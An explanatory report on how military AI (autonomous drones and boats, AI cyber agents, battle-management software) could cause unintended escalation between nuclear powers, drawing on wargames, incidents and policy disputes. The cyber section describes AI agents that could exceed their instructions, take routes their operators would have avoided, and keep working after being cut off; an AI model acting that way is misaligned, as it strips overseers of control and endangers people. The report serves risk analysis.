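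On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that selects targets for other weapons, as well as the drones.

Funding for autonomous warfare is growing quickly. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on the plans to establish it.

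### Autonomy in Ukraine

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS, but humans still do most of the work in these missions. An attack with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using its onboard camera, takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

Narrower kinds of autonomy are routine, such as software that recognises targets or helps a drone navigate. Jamming is a major reason for their use, since most drones crash or drift off course when they lose the link to their pilot. A common remedy is for the pilot to choose a target and for software to steer the drone over the last stretch, but the pilot cannot reverse that choice once the link is lost.

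It is unclear how far Russia has gone beyond this. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Russia's Lancet loitering munition also reportedly has some AI-based targeting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission. The wreckage would not necessarily show which kind of attack it was.

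The war in Ukraine is good evidence of what the technology can do in combat, but weaker evidence about escalation. The two sides were already fighting a major war, so a drone that selects the wrong target there is unlikely to start another war.

### Attacking the wrong target

The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 are still among the clearest cases of an automated weapon attacking the wrong target. Patriot's computer misclassified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no friendly identification signal from the aircraft, and the crew, who had very little time and thought they were under attack, fired. Both airmen aboard the Tornado died. The next day, an American F-16 pilot, warned by his instruments that a radar had locked on to him, fired at a Patriot battery and hit its radar. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot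 battery shot down a US Navy F-18 following an order that was only meant to ready the launchers.

Britain and the United States were allies and could investigate together. A rival that lost an aircraft in this way during a crisis would have good reason to suspect that someone had ordered the attack.

Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, but models that learn from examples can also fail in new surroundings, as Maven's did in the Philippines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. It may then perform badly in East Asia because its makers kept adjusting it to suit the test site. Peacetime testing may not expose the fault, and a fleet running the same software could make the same mistake everywhere at once.

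### Missions too risky for a crew

Uncrewed craft can go where a commander would hesitate to send people, such as close to an opponent's coast or into disputed waters. That is much of their military value, but it also means more encounters with opposing forces. If uncrewed boats were half as likely as crewed ones to cause an incident per encounter, but a navy sent out five times as many, it could expect two and a half times as many incidents.

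The places where these craft would be most useful also tend to be tense. The United States is developing fleets of small, cheap drones to create what planners call a "hellscape" for a Chinese force invading Taiwan. If the drones were also used for patrols before a war began, they would put large numbers of machines near Chinese ships while both governments were trying to avoid a war.

### A signal or a program?

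In a crisis, governments watch each other's forces for clues about intentions. A ship that turns away may signal restraint, and one that holds its course may signal resolve. If the ship has no crew, the opponent must also consider whether the manoeuvre was a commander's message, the normal behaviour of the program or a fault.

A government might try to turn this to its advantage, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. Michael Horowitz imagined the Cuban missile crisis with autonomous ships in a 2019 paper, which Keating (2026) describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, for Vox. President Kennedy could have programmed the ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the blockade line. Even Soviet leaders who doubted that Kennedy would give the order to fire would then have had reason to expect an attack, because the ships would not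 have needed a further order.

But nobody can see whether a ship's software would really fire, as the other driver can see a steering wheel fly out of a car, and the ship's owner might be able to change the setting in seconds. The threat is also dangerous if it works as designed, because the program would treat a ship that strayed over the line like one running the blockade.

Machines may misread signals as badly as people do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. In 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to signal the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its captain, who could not reach Moscow, came close to firing a nuclear torpedo before other officers on board talked him out of it. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to do that, although perhaps nobody would arm one with a nuclear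 torpedo.

### When nobody is on board

The main counterargument is that losing a drone kills nobody, which makes it easier for leaders to hold back. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The two countries disagreed over whether it was in international or Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on three Iranian sites, then called them off at the last moment. He said a general had told him to expect 150 deaths, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States instead imposed more sanctions and, according to press reports, launched a cyberattack.

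The decision would very likely have been different if Iran had killed an American crew. Losing a crewed aircraft also draws in more forces. After Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS.

However, the lack of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to attack the drone in the first place. An Iranian commander said that an American patrol plane with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If so, Iran showed some restraint by picking the target less likely to start a war, but it might not have fired at all if the crewed plane had been the only target. Uncrewed vehicles may therefore lead to more shoot-downs, each of which is easier to contain. Whether that makes war less likely overall depends on how often a shoot-down escalates anyway, which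 cannot be judged from a single case.

The case also provides little evidence about autonomous weapons, because the drone was unarmed and people were operating it remotely. If it had fired back and killed the Iranian missile crew, Tehran would have had deaths to respond to.

### Two wargames

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports an exploratory wargame about a near-future crisis in East Asia. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their uncrewed and AI-enabled forces, and they used this choice to signal resolve. At one point, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, since putting people at risk shows commitment. They expected machines to be worse than people at recognising signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

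Players in a wargame run by Jacquelyn Schneider's team at Stanford's Hoover Institution were more cautious. Keating took part in autumn 2025, alongside congressional-style staffers and China experts who played senior Chinese military leaders. In the scenario, American and Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan after an American arms sale. A Chinese commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and fire in response to threats. The system had never been used in combat and was 95% accurate in tests.

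Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In the game's script, the system then malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing some of those on board. The malfunction is therefore not evidence that such a system would fail. The game's result is the players' choice to keep a human in the loop, and Keating's account of the game is that of one participant.

The players had reason to be careful, because a system that is right about each contact 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 contacts. But their caution does not show what real commanders would do when facing incoming missiles. Players in RAND's game were willing to use higher autonomy settings, perhaps because the scenario or participants differed. Both games are more useful for showing how a crisis might unfold than for estimating how likely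 it is.

### An encounter at sea

Suppose two rival states each send an armed, uncrewed boat to patrol the same disputed waters. The boats detect each other at night, four kilometres apart, and head towards each other, each at 30 knots, so they will meet in about 130 seconds. One boat, Red, then fires a warning burst that lands well short of the other, Blue. Blue detects the gunfire, and its software mislabels it as an attack.

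With a human in the loop, Blue sends its video to an operator on shore and waits. The operator may notice where the shots landed and tell Blue to turn away, which would correct the software's mistake. But the operator could also make a bad decision and approve the shot, perhaps more readily because nobody seems to be aboard Red. If the link is slow or Red is jamming it, Blue holds its fire and its owner may lose the boat.

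With a human on the loop, Blue warns that it will fire in ten seconds unless the operator stops it. An operator watching only Blue has a reasonable chance of intervening in time. One supervising a dozen boats may still be working out which of them raised the alarm, and automation bias makes it tempting to trust the label. Under the 2023 directive, an American system of this kind could skip the senior review if it was meant to defend the boat against objects such as other uncrewed craft.

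With no human in the loop, Blue's boat fires at once. If Red's software works the same way, Red's boat fires back, and both may be sinking before either headquarters has seen any video. Each government then has a record of the other side shooting at its boat. Senior officials would have to approve an American version of this weapon twice, but they would do so years before the encounter, without knowing about this burst of gunfire.

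So far nobody has been hurt, and both governments could write off the boats. The incident would be much more serious if one of Blue's shots hit a crewed coastguard ship that Red was escorting. Blue's owner would have to explain that a program had decided to fire, and the other government would have no way to check. Agreed rules for routine encounters, such as a minimum distance between uncrewed craft, could prevent the incident under any of the three arrangements.

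### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed when AI is ready for such weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

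Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability.

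The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It objected to a supplier setting the limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Another official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would be unworkable in a fast-moving battle.

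The two sides therefore disagreed less about the weapons than about who should judge them. "Lawful" is a loose limit, since the directive bans no particular weapon and leaves the department to test reliability itself. Anthropic's limit was also weaker than it sounded, because it existed only in a contract and the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut it off.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the restrictions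 and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The rulings concern how the government treated a supplier and do not settle whether a language model is fit to control a weapon.

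### The four questions

The actions a weapon takes without human approval can change during a mission. A drone that needs permission to attack while its communications link works may attack without it if the link fails, so a useful description of the drone covers how it behaves when jammed. In peacetime, a safer default would be for the drone to return to base when it loses the link.

A weapon's communication links can spread errors, but they also help people stop them. An operator can intervene if the link is good, but one faulty update or false track could reach a whole fleet. A drone that has lost its link cannot pass a false label to the rest of the force, but nobody can recall it.

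The time a person has to check before firing ranges from minutes, for a boat that can wait, to seconds, for a missile defence system. If a drone has lost its communications link, there is no time at all. One advantage of uncrewed craft is that their owner can choose to lose the machine rather than fire early, which a captain with a crew to protect is much less free to do.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that even an attack on nuclear-capable forces need not lead to nuclear war. But Russia was using those bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine, and most of its nuclear arsenal was untouched. Uncrewed craft that could follow its missile submarines would threaten forces that Russia relies on to retaliate after a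 first strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list an American anti-submarine drone among the systems that developers have already demonstrated.

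## Cyber operations

A cyber operation can go on for months before the victim notices, and even then the victim may not know who was responsible or what the intruder wanted. By contrast, when two uncrewed boats exchange fire, both governments soon know that something happened and roughly where. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can perform long tasks, now carry out most of the work in some cyber operations.

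### From a weakness to an effect

A cyber operation has four broad stages. The intruder finds a weakness, such as a programming error, and gets into a network using an exploit, which is a tool or technique that takes advantage of that weakness. The intruder then stays hidden while working towards the part of the network that matters, and finally causes an effect. In espionage, the intruder copies data and leaves everything running, whereas in an attack the intruder alters, blocks or destroys data, which can also disable machinery that depends on it.

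Every stage of a cyber operation has depended on scarce, skilled people. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research on Russian cyber operations in Ukraine, which became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion as Russia used up its prepared tools. AI agents can reduce the need for such people by looking for errors in software, working on many targets in parallel and sorting through stolen files for the few worth sending back to the operator.

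Evidence that AI models can carry out cyberattacks has grown quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 targets around the world, and that the agent did 80–90% of the work. If people have to do only the remaining 10–20%, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. According to Just Security, the security firm Irregular found that leading models solved almost none of its expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025, but 60% by late autumn. In February 2026 OpenAI gave a model, 5.3-Codex, its "High" rating for cyber capability for the first time. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, reports that in the company's tests a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself.

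Governments want these capabilities. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption".

Nuclear command networks are much harder to attack than most networks. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, notes that an intruder may need physical access to a cable or a position from which to intercept an encrypted radio link. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains that attackers usually cannot test malicious software on the real target, and that the accuracy of their simulations is limited by their intelligence about it. An AI agent could therefore reach the final stage of an attack sooner without its operators being better able to predict the effects.

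### What the victim sees

A government that finds an intruder in its networks may be unable to tell espionage from preparation for an attack. Armed forces often break into an opponent's systems in peacetime so that they can disable them in a war. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) examined Chinese and American views and practices in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* and concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation from such intrusions in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed". Analysing the intruder's software can take longer than leaders have. Acton notes that even if analysts establish that the software can only copy data, destructive software could enter through the same weakness. Finding an intruder also shows the victim that some of its defences have failed, whereas a government that hides its missiles from satellites seldom learns whether the camouflage worked.

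An operation can also spread beyond its target. Malware meant for a conventional air-defence network might infect a connected system that serves nuclear forces, and physically separating the two networks does not always prevent this. An AI agent adds a further risk because it chooses its own route. If told to reach a certain command post, it might go through a system that its operators would have avoided had they known what it was for. The operators might not be able to call it back, since some agents can work inside a network without outside guidance. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI risk advocates and specialists in the ethics of military AI have both paid too little attention to the danger of losing control of such agents. Their argument is about what could happen, and they do not report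 a case in which a military agent escaped.

The victim of a cyber operation may blame the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official at the time, said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Investigators usually become more accurate with time, but they may not have much in a crisis. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that experts in a US–China dialogue warned in September 2026 that a cyber operation by an AI system could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Even correct attribution would not show whether a human had ordered the operation. If an AI agent exceeded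 its instructions, the government using it could truthfully say so and still not be believed.

Finally, an intruder can feed false data to commanders. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while showing the plant's operators normal readings. Schneider thinks attacks on trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. Modern warning systems combine so many sensors that corrupting one should have little effect, but the centres that process all the data are more tempting targets. If operators there discover that some data are false, they may stop trusting the rest, including data that show no attack is under way.

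Some of these dangers can arise without an intrusion. A government that believes its opponent can hack its nuclear forces undetected cannot be reassured by finding no evidence of a hack. Acton suggests that if an old communications link fails during a crisis, its operators may blame a cyberattack, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible for the fault.

### Entanglement

Many of these misunderstandings are more dangerous because of entanglement, which means that conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, missiles, bases or networks. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives several examples. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia keeps nuclear-capable bombers at the same bases as other aircraft. American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack, but they also help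 defend against conventional missiles.

Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and China is firing conventional missiles at American bases in the Pacific. American early-warning satellites detect each launch and alert the missile defences, so China has a good military reason to disable them, by hacking or other means. But the United States also relies on these satellites for its first warning of nuclear missiles heading for American cities. If they stopped working, American leaders might conclude that China had disabled them to prepare for a nuclear attack. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning".

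American leaders might feel pressure to escalate even if they did not expect a nuclear attack soon. US strategy includes plans to limit the damage of a nuclear war by destroying the enemy's weapons and intercepting those that remain. These plans depend on some of the same satellites and networks, so leaders who were losing them might act while the plans could still work, by bombing anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In 2018 the United States publicly said it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems.

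American attacks could have similar effects on China or Russia, which worry more about losing their second-strike capability. For example, the United States might attack a Russian radar to stop it tracking American satellites, but Russia also uses such radars to detect nuclear missiles. Russia might respond by dispersing its mobile missiles, which the United States could misread.

In every version, the attacker is trying to win a conventional war and damages nuclear command as a side effect. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" and thinks they are becoming more likely and more dangerous. Conventional and cyber weapons can reach more of the shared systems, American cost-cutting has left fewer backups, and all three countries are developing war plans that include attacks on an opponent's command systems.

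Separating the two kinds of forces is a possible remedy with several drawbacks. It would be expensive for Russia, and China may see an advantage in sharing, since an opponent might hesitate to attack a conventional missile unit that could also be nuclear. Schneider adds that separation could make a deliberate attack on a nuclear network more tempting, because the attacker would be surer of what it was hitting. Schneider prefers to protect networks with many small, overlapping links and command centres, although this is the most expensive and least efficient arrangement.

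No war between the United States and either China or Russia has tested Acton's argument. Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers is only a partial test, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow.

### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test how people might behave if they could hack an opponent's nuclear command, or knew that the opponent could hack theirs. The 580 players competed in 115 teams at sites including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Argentina. About 71% were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong rival.

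The game had two crises. In the first, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit against the rival's nuclear command, a vulnerability in its own, both, or neither. They told teams with the exploit that it would probably work and would stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Teams with the vulnerability read a nearly identical description of the rival's exploit against them.

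| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used its exploit in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none given | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Many teams treated the exploit as a discreet and less escalatory option, and then built larger plans around it. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second crisis included counterforce attacks, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other means such as air strikes. A little over 30% of the teams that had not received an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

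Knowing they were vulnerable did not lead teams to fire first. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work. But many vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate without the compromised network. Some gave lower-level commanders authority to launch, and others planned to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a successful cyberattack on nuclear command, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. Players took these steps to preserve deterrence, but the steps also made it easier for a nuclear war to start by accident.

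The figures for nuclear use come from about ten teams at most, so the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. The exploit was unrealistically powerful because the researchers wanted to be confident that, if it made no difference, weaker ones wouldn't either. Some of the players' confidence therefore came from the briefing, but the briefing cannot explain why teams without an exploit invented one, or why players put more faith in their own exploit than in the rival's.

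No opponent responded to the teams' moves. A real opponent might have punished overconfidence, but it might also have been overconfident, because it would not have known about the exploit. A state can parade a missile to deter an attack, but it has to keep an exploit secret, because the other side could fix the vulnerability if it knew. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that this secrecy gives states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a nuclear crisis.

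### The record of retaliation

Cyber operations have seldom led to military retaliation. Schneider's 2026 review cites wargames, survey experiments and collections of real incidents which suggest that cyber operations do not make crises more violent and sometimes calm them. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* also concludes that digital conflict does not typically lead to escalation. In a breach revealed in 2015, Chinese intelligence stole the security-clearance files of millions of American government employees and contractors, but the United States did not respond with force.

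There are several plausible reasons. Most cyber operations kill nobody, their physical effects tend to be limited or temporary, and people react to them less emotionally than to bombs. Secrecy lets a victim ignore an operation without appearing weak. Good exploits are also hard to build and keep, which limits how much damage an attacker can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) says that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale.

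A cyberattack can also replace a military strike. The reported U.S. cyberattack on Iran after it shot down an American drone in 2019 may be an example. Without that option, President Trump might have only imposed sanctions, or he might have gone ahead with the air strikes.

The record is limited evidence, though, because it consists mainly of operations that governments designed to avoid provoking a war. There is also no public set of cases in which one nuclear power attacked another's nuclear command during a crisis. The Cato Institute found in 2019 that cyber operations had not been escalatory, but warned that more aggressive American policies could change this. More recently, cyber operations have accompanied American military action in Iran and Venezuela, so a government that finds an intruder in its air-defence network may now have more reason to expect a missile attack.

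### Does the record apply to AI agents?

Some reasons for restraint should still hold when an AI agent runs the operation. Data theft is no more lethal when software selects the files, and the victim can still keep quiet about it. The campaign Anthropic disclosed did not lead to a military response. The Atlantic Council argues that the offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons.

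Other reasons depend on people. Just Security attributes part of the past restraint to careful human operators who could pause, redirect or abort an operation. It expects states to remain cautious even with highly autonomous agents, but it also expects more frequent attacks on military systems, with tools whose failures are less well understood. The shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes has limited the number of sophisticated operations, and agents relieve it. If a state ran five times as many operations, each would have to be one fifth as likely to cause a crisis to keep the total risk the same.

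Defenders will also have agents, which they can use to find and repair weaknesses before an intruder does, and perhaps to identify an intruder's software faster. If defence improves more than offence, fewer intrusions could succeed, leaving fewer that might be misunderstood. It is not yet clear which side will gain more, and poorly funded organisations such as local utilities already struggle to install routine software fixes.

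The record therefore gives good reason to expect that most espionage by AI agents will not start a war. It is much less reassuring about an agent that enters a network shared with nuclear forces while two nuclear powers are already fighting. Leaders would then be most afraid of an attack and least able to wait for an investigation. Proposals from the US–China dialogue would put nuclear systems off limits and require human control of consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

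### The four questions

An AI agent may do everything after the first instruction without approval, or it may stop and ask before it enters a new network or changes any data. Requiring approval before the agent alters or disrupts a system would prevent some unauthorised attacks, but the victim could still discover the intrusion and mistake it for an attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber capabilities, so the senior review it requires would not catch a badly designed agent.

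The agent's connections are harder to determine than those of a drone or a missile battery. Its operators may know their own systems well but have only a partial map of the opponent's, where a single trusted link could lead from a supply office to a command centre. Cutting the agent off from its operators may not stop it if it can continue without them.

An attacker can spend months reviewing a planned cyber operation and can usually postpone it. If other signs suggest that an attack is coming, the victim may have only minutes to assess an intrusion after finding it, and its analysts may be working with data that the intruder has altered.

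Whether a cyber operation threatens nuclear forces depends on how the opponent's networks are set up as well as on what the attacker intends. If the opponent uses the same satellite link for its conventional forces and for sending orders to its missile submarines, its leaders will see an operation against that link as an attack on their nuclear deterrent, even though the officers who approved it may have considered it remote from nuclear war.

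## Battle management

Battle management matches sensors to weapons and orders across a whole force, and so links the other uses of AI. Image-analysis software may find a target, decision-support software may propose a response, and an uncrewed boat or a cyber unit may carry it out. Once these systems share a network, a fault in one can spread to the others.

### The cycle

Suppose a navy is watching the waters around a disputed island. It repeats a cycle of six steps:

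1. Detect. A drone's radar picks up a ship that was not there an hour ago.
2. Identify. Software compares the radar return with other sensors and labels the ship a destroyer, a freighter or unknown.
3. Assign a weapon. The software lists what could reach the ship in time, such as a submarine or a missile battery on shore, and what support each would need.
4. Approve. A commander accepts, changes or rejects the proposal.
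5. Fire. The order goes to a crew or straight to a weapon.
6. Assess. Sensors check whether the ship is still moving, and the result starts a new cycle.

A large force runs many of these cycles at once, and they draw on the same aircraft and missiles. A battery that fires at one ship may have nothing left for the next. Militaries use software mainly because no staff officer can keep track of every sensor and weapon in a big battle.

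The US Air Force divides the work more finely. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes a model that breaks command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management. These include whether an object should become a target, which weapon suits it, and what sequence of actions would make up the attack. Each answer feeds into the next decision. The Air Force hopes to have a separate AI program for each decision.

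### American and Chinese programmes

The Pentagon's overall effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, aims to connect the sensors and weapons of every US service, and of allies, in one network. Progress has been slow because hundreds of systems from different makers have to exchange data. Maven already covers several steps of the cycle, and since April 2025 the Air Force has tested newer tools in a series of experiments called DASH.

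In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The tools were about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That is encouraging for the developers, but it also means that one flaw had made more than a fifth of the recommendations invalid.

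The third experiment tested whole plans, such as how to protect a disabled ship or where to send aircraft after an attack on their base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools produced a plan in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans.

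The gap is probably smaller in normal conditions. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and its developers had carefully reformatted the briefing documents so that the software could read them. The organisers deliberately gave people an hour to solve unfamiliar problems with unfamiliar data (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that planning was only one of the 13 decisions. Experiments continued in 2026, including one with the Space Force (Edwards, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, 2026).

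China's ambitions are at least as broad, though most of the public evidence concerns its aims. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) describes a military that wants to move from networked warfare to what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, with 2035 as an important milestone. Chinese analysts want AI to help with sensing, judgement, decisions and action. Yuan thinks China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is quickly narrowing the gap. The Chinese column in the table is based on Yuan's account.

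| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Maven scans images for objects | Wants AI to track moving objects |
| Identify | Maven labels objects; DASH tools judge which ones call for action | Wants automated target recognition |
| Assign a weapon | Maven ranks weapons; DASH tools propose weapons and whole plans | Wants AI to select targets and support commanders' decisions |
| Approve | A human approves strikes | Little public information |
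| Fire | People order most attacks; some missile defences have an automatic mode | Developing autonomous weapons |
| Assess | Maven reviews damage reports and updates target lists | Little public information |

### From approving shots to approving plans

A tool that produces 6,000 solutions to 20 problems gives a commander 300 options for each problem. Spending ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would take nearly 17 hours. The software therefore has to rank the options, and the commander will probably look only at the top few.

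In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes this as a move from a human in the loop, who helps create the options, to a human on the loop, who leaves "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" to the computer and then makes some final decisions. Under the more common definition, a person who must approve each action is in the loop wherever the options came from. An assurance that a human is in the loop may therefore mean different things to an Air Force planner and a diplomat.

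The next change is that a commander approves a whole plan at once. The plan might contain 40 actions, such as jamming a radar, moving a tanker aircraft and firing at three ships. A commander who is checking whether the plan will work could easily miss the one action that an opponent would regard as a major escalation. At a further stage, a commander might approve only rules, such as "intercept any missile heading for the fleet", and leave the software to apply them.

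Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and is now at CNAS, compares this role to a coach on the sidelines. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, he imagined commanders adjusting the guidance for thousands of drones without being able to intervene in each engagement. He thought this was several decades away. AI has advanced quickly since then, but Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that these advances matter less than how fast armed forces can absorb the technology, and that they absorb it slowly.

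If officers and lawyers approve rules in advance, they can discuss each one for weeks, which may produce a better decision than a tired commander can make in 20 seconds. But they cannot foresee every situation. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) gives the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A ship's captain can work out what that requires when a fishing boat blocks the way. The paper said that the AI of the time could not understand such guidance. Today's language models can discuss it sensibly, but an armed force would still need evidence that they would apply it as its captains do.

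### One error, many users

Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that copies of one program can all make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. Even if every weapon still has a human operator, an error in a shared picture of the battle can similarly lead many operators to make the same mistake.

Suppose 100 command posts each misidentify 1% of the aircraft they see. If their errors are independent, on average one post will be wrong about any given aircraft, and the other 99 can correct it. If all 100 instead rely on one program to identify aircraft, with the same 1% error rate, the average number of mistaken posts is unchanged, but all 100 will be wrong together about one aircraft in 100, and none will be able to correct the others.

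Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another too quickly for people to step in. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the main failures took place within 13 seconds. The operators were formally on the loop, but they faced some 2,000 alarms and did not know what was happening. They took eight minutes to find a valve that someone had wrongly left closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that had stuck open.

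Even a rare fault can cause accidents when a system is used often. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements in Iraq. But 60 batteries operated beneath 41,000 coalition flights, so the two errors came from millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft. Human crews stopped the batteries after each mistake, and Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more aircraft.

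### When two systems react to each other

An armed force can test its own network, but not how it will behave against an enemy's real software. Yuan reports a Chinese concern that neither side can accurately predict the other's AI decisions, because it is hard to tell what those decisions are based on.

Imagine that Blue's software switches on extra radars after losing sight of a Red ship. Red's software treats the radars as preparation for an attack, so it jams them and moves its missile launchers. Blue's software treats the jamming as confirmation and orders its aircraft into the air. Each reaction is sensible by itself, and no component has malfunctioned.

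Suppose each reaction takes 20 seconds and a human review takes ten minutes. Thirty reactions can occur before the first review is finished, and by then the reviewers are assessing a situation that no longer exists. Actual times would vary widely.

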